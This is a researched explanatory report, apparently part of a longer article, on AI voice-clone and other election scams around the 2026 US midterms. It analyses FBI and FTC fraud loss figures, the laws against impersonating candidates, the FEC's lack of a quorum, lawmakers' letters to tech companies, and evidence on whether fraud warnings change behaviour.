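Criminals "use fake audio to request campaign contributions", according to AARP's *4 Common Election Scams to Avoid This Year* (2026). A supposed candidate asks for a donation and tells the listener to press a number, which connects the call to a "representative". AARP took this description from ID Watchdog, a consumer site owned by the credit agency Equifax, and named no candidate, victim or date. The FBI's October alert and Markovic's headline about it were no more specific. Such scams may happen, but none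 of these sources gives a case that can be checked.

The best-documented theft from a political donor by impersonation used a misspelt email address. On 24 December 2024 a donor got an email from someone posing as Steve Witkoff, co-chair of the committee raising money for Trump's inauguration. The committee's real addresses ended in "t47inaugural.com", but the scammer had replaced the "i" in "inaugural" with a lowercase "L". Two days later the donor sent $250,300 in cryptocurrency. The FBI traced the payment and recovered $40,300 of it, according to *United States Seeks Recovery of $40,300 in Cryptoscheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. Prosecutors said the scammer was in Nigeria and didn't mention AI.

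This wasn't strictly a campaign donation, because an inaugural committee pays for celebrations after an election. But the donor intended to give to a political committee, and the scam diverted a quarter of a million dollars by changing just one letter.

No confirmed case of someone using an AI clone of a candidate to steal donations seems to have emerged in the month after the November vote either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers and policy experts held a few days before the election. They discussed how AI affects election offices and the information voters get, so the article provides little information about fraud in the last days of the campaign.

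### Why the missing cases prove little

It is too soon to expect a full record of these thefts, because cases can take months to become public. Skene first fell for the scam in about July 2025, but the press didn't report her case until June 2026. Prosecutors announced the inaugural committee theft six months after it happened. If someone gave money to an AI imitation of a candidate in October 2026, the case might not appear in any public document until well into 2027.

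Many such thefts would never be identified. As with any fake PAC, the donor may not find out that her money went to a scammer. If she does, she may not bother to report a loss of $25. Even if she reports it, she probably won't have recorded the call, and without a recording nobody can test whether the voice was artificial. Police might log the case as an ordinary fake fundraising call.

A large robocall campaign that used a candidate's cloned voice to ask for money would probably have come to light by now, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who get a fake call recognises it and complains publicly. The Biden robocall reached as many as 25,000 people, so it would have prompted up to about 25 complaints, and the attorney general did have complaints by the next day. A scammer who called only 200 likely donors would have an 18% chance of prompting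 even one.

Donation theft with cloned voices may also be rare because it pays badly. A scammer would need well over 20,000 donations of $25 to match what Skene says she lost, so one who can imitate a politician convincingly has good reason to advertise a fake investment instead.

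## How much money is lost, and how much of it can be put down to AI?

People reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, including about $893 million in complaints that mentioned AI. Both figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first to count AI-related complaints.

| | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
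| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Average loss | About $20,700 | About $39,900 | |

The average AI-related loss is nearly twice the overall average. About two thirds of the gap is due to investment fraud, which costs victims about $118,500 on average and made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. For all other crimes combined, the average loss was about $14,500 when the complaint mentioned AI and $13,100 overall. AI may explain some of the rest of the gap, but people who lose more may also write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

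### How a complaint comes to count as AI-related

IC3 assigns a complaint one crime type, such as investment fraud or identity theft. It can then add a label, called a descriptor, for cryptocurrency, crimes against children or AI. The AI label means only that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It doesn't require evidence that the scammer used AI.

Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write to two people and takes $10,000 from each. If one victim writes in her complaint that the messages must have come from AI, and the other's complaint doesn't mention AI, only the first victim's $10,000 counts as AI-related.

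The count of complaints that mention AI probably far understates how often scammers use it. Of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints, 803, or 0.4%, mentioned AI, although by one estimate from April 2025, AI was already writing about half of all spam emails. Spam isn't the same as phishing, and IC3's category includes phone calls, but the gap is still very large. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion, largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. If the daily ChatGPT users whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed are typical of these groups, AI played some part in most of those losses.

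The FBI makes a weaker argument for the same conclusion. It says the gap between total investment losses of over $8 billion and AI-related ones of $632 million shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the gap would look the same if most of the scammers had used no AI.

The count could also be too high. Someone who pays for a fake "AI trading bot" will probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the bot never existed. The FTC told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that false claims about AI products, including their power to make money, had become more common. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and the FBI doesn't separate scams that used AI from scams that only advertised it. Victims can also mistake a real voice for an AI-generated one, as Barrington's listeners did about a third of the time when they heard a real voice.

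The security news site SecureWorld (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses in which scammers used AI somewhere, but not for losses that AI caused. For example, if a scam compound steals $10 million a year with the help of a chatbot and would have stolen $8 million with human translators, it used AI in the theft of all $10 million, but AI caused only $2 million of the losses. Nobody seems to have measured the losses caused by AI nationally, and they could be above or below $893 million.

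The FBI's tables are also inconsistent. The number of complaints that involved cryptocurrency and mentioned AI is 7,623 in the AI table but 8,712 in the cryptocurrency table. The crime types in the AI table add up to only about 13,500 complaints, so almost 8,900 of the 22,364 AI complaints have no listed type. The FBI doesn't explain either discrepancy, so the AI figures are best treated as approximate.

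### Why the figures can't size the election schemes

IC3 has 26 crime types, and none of them is for elections. The FBI doesn't say where it would put the four schemes in its October warning, but these seem the closest matches:

| Scheme | Closest crime type | Complaints in 2025 | Losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign investment pool | Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
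| Fake PAC | Charity | 662 | $7.9 million | $0.5 million |
| Merchandise that never ships | Non-payment/non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $3.7 million |
| Fake voter registration page | Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $10.3 million |

Each row covers every fraud of that type, including fake crypto exchanges and undelivered goods, and the election versions may be a tiny fraction. Some of the categories also fit election scams poorly. A PAC isn't a charity, so IC3 might file a complaint about a fake PAC under "Other", which had $512 million in losses. And 2025 had no federal general election, so even a separate election category would have been of little use for estimating losses in the midterms.

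*Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), based on interviews with about 51,200 adults for the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics, estimates that 342,000 people had given money to a fake charity or crowdfunding appeal in the previous 12 months. Half of them lost $30 or less, and together they lost about $27 million. Only about 9% told the police, though that figure is based on very few cases. The published results don't separate out political donations, but fake PACs probably follow the same pattern, so they could deceive many people and still add little to total national losses.

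The FTC announced in June that it had received over a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Nearly $1 billion of that went to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as the government. The agency gave no separate figure for fake candidates or campaigns.

Very few impersonation complaints to IC3 mention AI. Victims of government impersonation reported losing $798 million, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $7.1 million of that, or 0.9%. The FBI gives no total for losses to voice cloning. The nearest figure is just over $5 million for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, often one who urgently needs money.

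### Losses by age

Average losses rise steadily with age:

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.74 billion | $11,400 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.68 billion | $29,500 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

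About a fifth of complaints gave no age. Among the rest, people aged 60 and over filed a quarter of the complaints and suffered 46% of the losses. Their reported losses rose by 59% in a year, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000 each. Morgan found no significant difference between age groups in how common fraud was, so older people don't necessarily fall for scams more often. Novak (2026) points out in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* that they have more to lose, since baby boomers hold about half of the country's wealth.

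People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. They mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. They may encounter AI less often or be less likely to recognise it.

The FTC's figure for the same age group is much lower, at about $3 billion in 2025. The two totals can't be added, because the FTC's database includes reports from IC3. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that investment scams accounted for $1.06 billion of the $3 billion, up 42%.

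The FTC also estimated that older people lost between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, including losses they never reported. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the lower figure as $13.3 billion. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how many of the biggest losses go unreported. The 6% of older victims who reported losing $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money. The true total is fairly close to the reported one if most people who lose that much report it, but many times higher if they report it as rarely as people who lose $50. The FTC said that underreporting of high losses "is not well understood", Novak reported.

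### Testing the $148.2 billion estimate

A more precise-looking number comes from Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), which the advocacy group updated in July. It puts the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, or $1,009 per household. The method has two steps:

1. Morgan's survey found that about 14% of fraud victims told the police, or one in seven.
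2. The group therefore multiplied the FBI's $20.877 billion by 7.1.

This method can overstate losses because 14% is the share of victims who report, not the share of losses that are reported. Suppose one person loses $10,000 and reports it, while nine people lose $100 each and don't. Since 10% of the victims reported, the method would multiply the reported $10,000 by ten and estimate total losses of $100,000, when the ten people actually lost $10,900.

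In the original March edition, the Consumer Federation of America acknowledged that people with larger losses may report more often, but said there was no reliable national estimate of the difference. The survey it relied on does include figures for this. Morgan found that victims who told the police had lost $1.457 billion of the $3.250 billion total, or 45%. That implies a multiplier of about 2.2, which would bring the 2025 estimate down to $47 billion.

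The lower multiplier isn't reliable either. Telling the local police is different from filing a complaint with IC3, and only 10% of the victims surveyed had told any federal consumer agency, a category that included IC3. The survey also capped very large losses to protect people's privacy. It found too few investment fraud victims to publish the share who went to the police, although investment fraud makes up 41% of the losses reported to IC3.

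The Consumer Federation of America also applied its multiplier to companies' losses, even though the survey covered only individuals. This raised the figure for business email compromise, in which scammers typically trick a company into wiring them money, from $3 billion to $21.6 billion.

Other reporting rates give very different totals. The table applies several of them to the FBI's 2025 figures. The Consumer Federation of America cited the Pew Research Center and IC3 rates in March, and the last rate comes from the FTC's testimony.

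| Reporting rate | Multiplier | All losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the money lost (Morgan) | 2.2 | $47 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 26% of people who lost money online told law enforcement (Pew survey, 2025) | 3.8 | $80 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 14% of victims told the police (Consumer Federation of America's choice) | 7.1 | $148 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 10% of victims complain to IC3 (lower end of its then head's estimate, 2018) | 10 | $209 billion | $8.9 billion |
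| 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau | 20.8 | $435 billion | $18.6 billion |

The first two rows show that losses could be lower than the Consumer Federation of America's estimate, although the group calls its choice conservative and in March described the result as a floor. Actual losses are almost certainly well above $20.9 billion, since most victims don't report, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as $148.2 billion.

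The $6.3 billion estimate for AI is even weaker. Multiplying by 7.1 is meant to account for unreported scams, but it doesn't correct for reported scams in which the victim failed to notice AI, and it also multiplies any cases in which the victim wrongly suspected it. The group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), confusingly claims that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", although the $148.2 billion already includes those losses.

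### When figures for 2026 are due

The FBI published its 2025 report on 6 April 2026, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, so the report covering the midterms will probably appear around April 2027. The FTC may publish its figures slightly earlier, as it gave Congress its 2025 totals in March. Unless the FBI adds an election category, its new report won't show how much victims lost to the four schemes either. It will allow the first year-on-year comparison of AI-related complaints, but a rise would be hard to interpret because, after a year of news about deepfakes, more victims may mention AI even if scammers use it no more than before.

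## Which laws cover an AI-impersonated candidate, and who enforces them?

Suppose a scammer clones the voice of a US Senate candidate, uses it to record a request for $50, and has a computer play the recording to 20,000 mobile phones. Six hundred people pay, and he keeps the $30,000. He has broken at least three federal laws, all of which Congress wrote before voice clones existed, so the harder problem is finding him.

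| Law | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Taking money by deceit over interstate phone or internet connections | Justice Department | Up to 20 years in prison per count |
| Ban on fraudulent solicitation | Falsely claiming to act for a federal candidate or party to raise money | FEC (civil), Justice Department (criminal) | Civil fines; up to 5 years in prison for larger sums |
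| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Calling mobile phones with an artificial or recorded voice without consent | FCC, state attorneys general, the people called | $500 per call in a private lawsuit, or up to $1,500 if deliberate |
| Truth in Caller ID Act | Displaying a false number in order to defraud or cause harm | FCC, state attorneys general | Fines |
| FTC impersonation rule | Posing as a government body or business | FTC | Fines of up to about $53,000 per violation (2025) |

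### Wire fraud and the ban on posing as a candidate

To prove wire fraud, prosecutors have to show that the scammer meant to take people's money by lying about something important, and that he used an interstate connection to do it. They don't have to prove that the voice was artificial, because a human mimic who read the same script would commit the same crime. The case therefore doesn't depend on software that detects cloned voices, which is unreliable.

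The ban on fraudulent solicitation fits the call even more closely. Since 2002, federal law has prohibited anyone from falsely claiming to speak or act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. For a deliberate violation, the FEC can seek a civil fine of up to twice the amount involved, which would be $60,000 here.

In 2023 the campaign group Public Citizen asked the FEC to write a regulation on deceptive AI in campaign advertising. The commission declined, and in September 2024 it instead issued an interpretation that the law on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses, including AI. The interpretation didn't make anything newly illegal, but it made it harder for a scammer to argue that a law from 2002 doesn't cover voice clones.

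The ban protects only federal candidates and parties. If the scammer had cloned a candidate for governor, the FEC would have had no case, although he would still have committed wire fraud, and probably theft under state law.

### AI voices in robocalls

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore need consent before using an AI-generated voice in a call to a mobile phone.

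The ruling adds little in the example, because the scammer plays a recording and the law already covered recorded voices. It matters more for a chatbot that generates its replies during the call. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a person who speaks live through voice conversion software, since a human is still talking. Courts may also disagree with the FCC, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that judges hearing lawsuits under the Act don't have to accept the agency's reading of it.

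The Act requires consent from the person receiving the call, not the candidate. It limits how people make automated calls, regardless of whose voice they use. A campaign can lawfully play an authorised clone of its candidate to supporters who agreed to such calls, provided it identifies itself.

If all 20,000 people sued and won, the scammer would owe them $10 million, or up to $30 million if the court found that he broke the law deliberately. But they would have to identify him before they could sue. The FCC has also had trouble collecting its fines. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the agency had ordered robocallers to pay $208 million since 2015 and had collected $6,790.

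### The gap in the FTC's rule

The FTC's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, covers people who pose as a government body, a business, or an officer of either. A scammer who runs a fake state voter registration page clearly falls under it.

The rule is harder to apply to a cloned candidate, because a sitting senator might count as a government officer but a challenger doesn't. The rule's definition of a business includes non-profits that provide goods or services, so the FTC could argue that the scammer was posing as an agent of the campaign committee. Nobody seems to have tested that argument in court.

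In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of any individual, which would have removed the doubt. It also proposed covering companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for illegal impersonation. That could have applied to some voice-cloning services. The FTC does not seem to have adopted either change.

### What happened to the man behind the Biden robocall

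The case against Steve Kramer, who arranged the 2024 robocall, shows how much depends on the law prosecutors choose. New Hampshire charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025.

Kramer argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. His lawyer also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, since the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden hadn't put himself on the ballot. Jurors don't give reasons, so we can't know which argument persuaded them. Neither argument would help a scammer charged with wire fraud over the $30,000, because that charge doesn't depend on whether the election was real or whether the person impersonated was a candidate.

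The acquittal didn't cancel the FCC's $6 million penalty, which was for making the calls appear to come from the phone number of a former state party chair. Kramer said he wouldn't pay. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million in August 2024. It had attested, at the highest level of assurance, that the caller was entitled to use the number.

### Why state deepfake laws mostly miss theft

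By mid-2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political campaigns. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to address fakes that damage a candidate or mislead voters.

A 2019 Texas law, one of the earliest, made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It would not cover the scammer in the example, because he used audio and wanted money. He may not care who wins, and the cloned candidate may say nothing that would change a vote. If he made his calls in August, they would also fall outside the 30-day period. Other states have longer periods and include audio, but many still require an intent to harm a candidate or affect the election.

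Many states allow political deepfakes if they are labeled as AI-made. This may help with attack ads from a party that wants to stay within the law, but scammers won't label the deepfakes they use to steal from people.

Courts have been sceptical of the broader laws. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged two California laws after he published a video that cloned Kamala Harris's voice. One law restricted deceptive election content before a vote, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. A federal judge blocked most of the first law in October 2024. In August 2025 he struck that law down under the First Amendment and rejected the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts.

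Minnesota's law survived an early challenge from Kohls and a state legislator in January 2025, but on grounds that had little to do with whether it is constitutional. The judge found that the law probably didn't apply to Kohls's labelled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to seek an urgent order. X, Elon Musk's social media company, filed a separate challenge that April.

These cases are about political speech, and a law against stealing donations would be much easier to defend in court. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the main opinion distinguished such lies from false claims made to obtain money, which the government can punish. A state could therefore probably ban using an AI clone of a candidate to solicit money, without the parody problem that led to California's law being struck down.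 The ban might add little, since such a call is already fraud.

### An election regulator that couldn't vote

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners for its most important decisions, but it has not had four since 1 May 2025. The FEC (2026) told a court in April that it couldn't authorise its lawyers to defend a case against it.

A year into its shutdown, the FEC still couldn't investigate suspected violations, impose fines, write rules or hold public meetings, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). It continued to publish committees' filings, so donors could look up a PAC. If the cloned candidate had complained to the FEC in October 2026, staff could have logged her complaint, but the commission couldn't have voted to pursue it.

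President Trump announced two nominees to the FEC in February 2026, both Republicans. Democratic senators objected that he had left out a Democrat, and wrote that this added to their fear that he would interfere in open cases involving his own campaign, according to *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners* (Office of Sen. Alex Padilla). But the two remaining commissioners are both Democrats, so confirming both nominees would split the commission evenly. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, FEC chair Shana Broussard (2026) urged the Senate to move immediately, writing that six commissioners would be best but that the commission would take four.

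On 1 December a Senate committee advanced both nominees on a party-line vote. In *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, Greenwood (2026) expected the full Senate to confirm them before Republicans lose their majority in January. They would inherit more than 300 cases, nearly a third of which are close to the five-year deadline for enforcement. The agency has lost many experienced staff. Because enforcement takes four votes, a four-member commission can act only when all its members agree.

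The shutdown gives scammers only limited protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that campaign finance law stays in force while the FEC lacks a quorum, that the FEC can enforce it later, and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The FEC would have until October 2031 to act on a call made in October 2026. Even at full strength, it would have been too slow to stop the calls, because it must notify the accused and allow 15 days for a reply before voting on whether to investigate. The lack of a quorum probably matters more for registered scam PACs, because the FEC can at least find their operators.

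### Callers abroad

If the scammer is overseas, American prosecutors can still charge him, but they need another country to arrest him and hand him over. In the Trump Bucks case, for example, both defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

Nobody seems to publish what share of overseas phone scammers police catch. The nearest figure is a 2018 estimate by the think tank Third Way that about 3 in every 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. It covers all kinds of online crime, including crime by Americans at home, so the rate for callers abroad may well be lower.

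Regulators can more easily reach the companies that carry the calls than a caller abroad. A call from abroad has to enter the American phone network through a US company, and the FCC can order that company to block the traffic or fine it, as it did with Lingo. This can stop a robocall campaign even if the caller is never identified, but it works much less well against someone who makes a few dozen calls through an encrypted app.

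### How much help the federal government still gave

Besides prosecuting people, federal agencies can warn states and companies about a threat in time for them to block it. The Trump administration cut back part of this work in early 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared information about foreign interference with technology companies. CISA stopped funding a national network that election offices used to exchange warnings about cyberattacks.

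The administration said these bodies had strayed from their proper jobs. Bondi wrote that closing the task force would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of abuse by prosecutors. Homeland Security officials said CISA had drifted into policing speech and should return to protecting infrastructure.

CISA did continue to work on elections. On 24 September 2026, it released a plan that described threats to election systems and the services it offered (Swenson, 2026, *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms*). Federal agencies were also still warning the public, with three FBI alerts on 15 October and a joint FBI and CISA alert the next day.

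Critics said this was too little and too late. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, described a federal retreat from coordinating election security as early as January (*How State Legislators Can Protect Election Integrity and Security*, 2026). In June three Democratic senators accused the administration of poor preparation, insufficient coordination with election officials and unsupported claims about weaknesses in voting systems (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Padilla, Peters Demand Answers on Election Security Preparations*, 2026). By September Democrats were pressing Homeland Security for money and warning that "time is running out" (McLaughlin, *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*, 2026).

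Most of these critics were the administration's political opponents, but the reporting supports part of their case. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published the day before the FBI's scam alert, cited sources who described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Defense One ran the same article with the stronger word "retreat" in the headline.

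Some states had already started building their own networks for sharing warnings. Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, linked this to mistrust of the federal government as well as money. The administration had fired people at the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports election offices, and the Justice Department had sent states a warning about their voter rolls. Officials feared a criminal investigation if they didn't follow federal directives. Officials with that fear may hesitate to share information with the FBI.

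The concern about coordination was bipartisan. In July, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked four agencies to work together on AI threats to the midterms (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler, Gottheimer Urge Federal Agencies to Coordinate Against AI Threats*, 2026). The four included the FEC, which couldn't hold a meeting.

Most of this dispute is about foreign propaganda and attacks on election offices, so it does not show that the FBI had stopped pursuing fraud. People scammed by a cloned candidate would still report the theft to IC3, and the FBI could still investigate. Weak cooperation matters more in cases like the Fulton County polling-place texts, where a warning has to reach voters within hours to be of use.

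### What lawmakers asked of technology companies

Few federal laws target deepfakes, and members of Congress have mostly responded by writing letters. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to AI companies, social media firms and makers of editing software. According to MeriTalk, he asked the AI companies for more safeguards against misuse, particularly impersonation and misinformation. In his letter to Anthropic, Warner (2026) called voluntary pledges and a patchwork of state laws "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media. One of these pledges was an accord that technology companies signed before the 2024 elections.

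Other letters had less to do with stolen donations. In May, Lawler and Gottheimer, worried about voters who get their information from chatbots, gave AI companies 30 days to explain, among other things, what data they train their models on (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026). In June, a group of civil society organisations stressed the danger of false information about where and how to vote (Verified Voting, *A Call to Tech Companies*, 2026).

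In August, Congressman Kevin Mullin and 18 other House members wrote to Meta to object to its rollback of election safeguards (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards*, 2026). They asked what Facebook pages have to disclose about who controls them, and whether Meta checks that information. The answers would be useful for judging any page that advertises with a politician's face, since the Tech Transparency Project had found many scammers among Meta's biggest political advertisers.

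The best-known letter went out in October, about two weeks before the vote. Warner, Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle, all senior Democrats on committees that oversee elections or intelligence, urged technology executives to "enhance--not reduce--your election security efforts", according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they wanted stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. Deceptive AI content would include a cloned candidate who asks for money, but theft doesn't seem to have been the main concern.

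Warner told reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 of the largest technology companies. He said they had promised to remove AI-made election fakes or label them clearly, and had "hugely failed". Belmore (2026) noted in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* that Warner was running for re-election. His complaint may be fair, but it doesn't measure how many fakes the companies missed.

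No company seems to have published a reply. A week later OpenAI set up an election "war room" to stop people from misusing its models and the models from acting in a rogue way (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*). The timing suggests a response to the general pressure on AI companies, but there is no evidence that OpenAI did it because of the letter. The war room also didn't let OpenAI see scammers who used another company's voice generator.

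The companies could ignore the letters because the Democrats who signed them were in the minority and couldn't compel an answer. Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas on 3 January 2027, when they take control of both chambers. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have said they will pursue, including those on platforms and elections.

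## Does the FBI's advice protect voters and donors?

The FBI's most useful tips are to confirm that contact details belong to the organisation a caller or sender names, and to check voter registration at vote.gov. People can follow both without judging whether a voice or message is fake. The other tips stop only some versions of the four schemes. Trials of similar warnings suggest that many people won't change their behaviour after seeing one alert.

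### Each tip against its scheme

| Tip | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the committee on the FEC's register | Donations to an invented committee | A scammer who uses a real committee's name; a registered scam PAC |
| Read the committee's accounts | Donations to a scam PAC with a record of high costs | New PACs, false accounts and impostors |
| Confirm that contact details belong to the organisation | Donations to an impostor | A hacked campaign account; a registered scam PAC |
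| Remember that a donation isn't an investment | Payments into a campaign investment pool | Fake investments that don't involve a donation |
| Check the seller on BBB.org | Orders from a shop with a bad record | New shops |
| Check registration at vote.gov | Data theft through a fake registration page | False messages about polling places |
| Don't give personal data to strangers or click unknown links | Most phishing | Scams in which the victim trusts the sender |

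The tip about investments is the simplest. It protects anyone who believes it from campaign investment pools, and they don't need to look anything up.

The FEC tips take more work to follow, and PACs' financial reports come out late. A PAC's last regular report before a general election covers its finances only up to 20 days before the vote, which in 2026 was 14 October, the day before the FBI's alert. PACs didn't have to report later spending until 3 December, except for large independent expenditures, which they must report within a day or two.

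The register can also make an honest group look suspicious. *Beware of election season fraud* (Pramik, 2024) tells donors that a PAC missing from the register is a scam, but a group that works only on state races may not have to register with the FEC. The article also suggests checking that a web address starts with "https" and that the PAC asks about the donor's job and citizenship. A scammer can easily ask the same questions, and "https" shows only that the connection is encrypted.

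Looking up a shop on BBB.org works only if earlier customers complained about it under the same name. *Is that campaign merch store official?* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that researchers traced 30 unofficial Texas campaign shops to two sellers, who sold goods for rival Republicans and Democrats. A seller with that many shops can abandon one that attracts complaints. Following the shop link on the candidate's own website is safer.

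Vote.gov is much better protection because it directs voters to their state's official site, whatever a text has told them. In September 2026, voters from Pennsylvania to Virginia got a text that told them to "verify your voter profile ASAP", according to AARP. A fraud expert from the credit agency Experian said the link was meant to install malicious software. A voter who went to vote.gov instead would avoid the link whether or not the expert was right. The FBI's companion alert on election crimes recommended other official sites, including USA.gov, for information on polling places.

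"Do not click unknown links" is the hardest tip to follow because real campaigns text links to strangers every day. A more practical rule is never to pay or enter personal details on a page reached through an unexpected message. People who want to donate can go directly to the campaign's site instead.

### What to do about a suspicious donation call

Suppose a woman gets a call in her senator's voice. He asks for $50 before midnight and offers to take her card number. She could respond like this:

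1. She says she will donate online and hangs up. She doesn't have to accuse anyone of lying.
2. She doesn't call back the number on her screen, because scammers can falsify caller ID, and she ignores any link the caller sends.
3. She looks up the senator on the FEC's website, finds his authorised committee and goes to the web address on its registration form. A search engine might show her a lookalike site.
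4. If she still wants to give, she donates there, after checking that the payment page names the same committee.

The campaign gets her $50 a few minutes later if the call was genuine, and the scammer gets nothing if the voice was a clone or a human mimic. She doesn't have to decide which it was, and both listeners and detection software often get that wrong.

The FBI (2025) gave similar advice in its December alert about fake officials. It said people should verify a known contact's new number or app through a channel they have already confirmed. Massimo Moratti might have kept his money if he had hung up and called the Italian defence ministry's switchboard.

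The method fails if the scammer controls the channel the donor trusts, for example by hacking a campaign's real email account. It also doesn't help with a scam PAC, because the website and the bank account it leads to really do belong to the PAC.

### Do warnings change what people do?

No trial seems to have tested the FBI's election alert. The closest comparison is a message that the Danish bank Spar Nord sent through its online banking portal in September 2020, mainly to customers over 40. It told them to hang up on anyone who asked for personal information and to call the bank. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers over the six months before and after the message. It found no significant effect, even though about 60% of the frauds were vishing (phishing by phone), which the message described.

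With only 247 cases, the researchers could have missed a small benefit. But the result is discouraging for the FBI, because the bank wrote directly to its customers, while most voters would hear of an FBI alert only through the news. Hanging up and calling back protects people who do it, but a single mass message may not persuade many people to do so.

Most people may not need the FBI's warning. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers posed as a fictitious government agency and contacted older adults about their retirement benefits. Of those contacted, 68.5% didn't engage, while 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three quarters of that second group gave personal information. A warning therefore has to reach people like these, roughly one in eight of those contacted, who may be among the least likely to read FBI alerts.

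Warnings aimed at known victims have done better. In *Calling all fraud fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) worked with US postal inspectors on a randomised trial of 2,253 mail fraud victims. Some got a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer, then five more mailings two weeks apart. Over four months, these mailings cut the share who fell for another mail scam by five percentage points compared with victims who got nothing.

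*A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), an earlier summary of the trial, put the relative reduction at 22.4% for the full series and 8.6% for the letter alone. Together, the figures imply that repeat victimisation fell from about 22% to 17%. This is unusually good evidence because the inspectors tracked real payments instead of quiz answers. However, the recipients had already lost money to scams, and nobody has shown that the campaign would work against fraudulent texts or calls.

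Short lessons can help too. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?*, showed Americans a brief video or text about investment fraud, then asked them to consider three investments, two of which had signs of fraud. The lesson made people less interested in those two. According to Jensen and colleagues, the effect faded but was still there after six months if people got a reminder at three months. Of these trials, this one is the most relevant to campaign investment pools.

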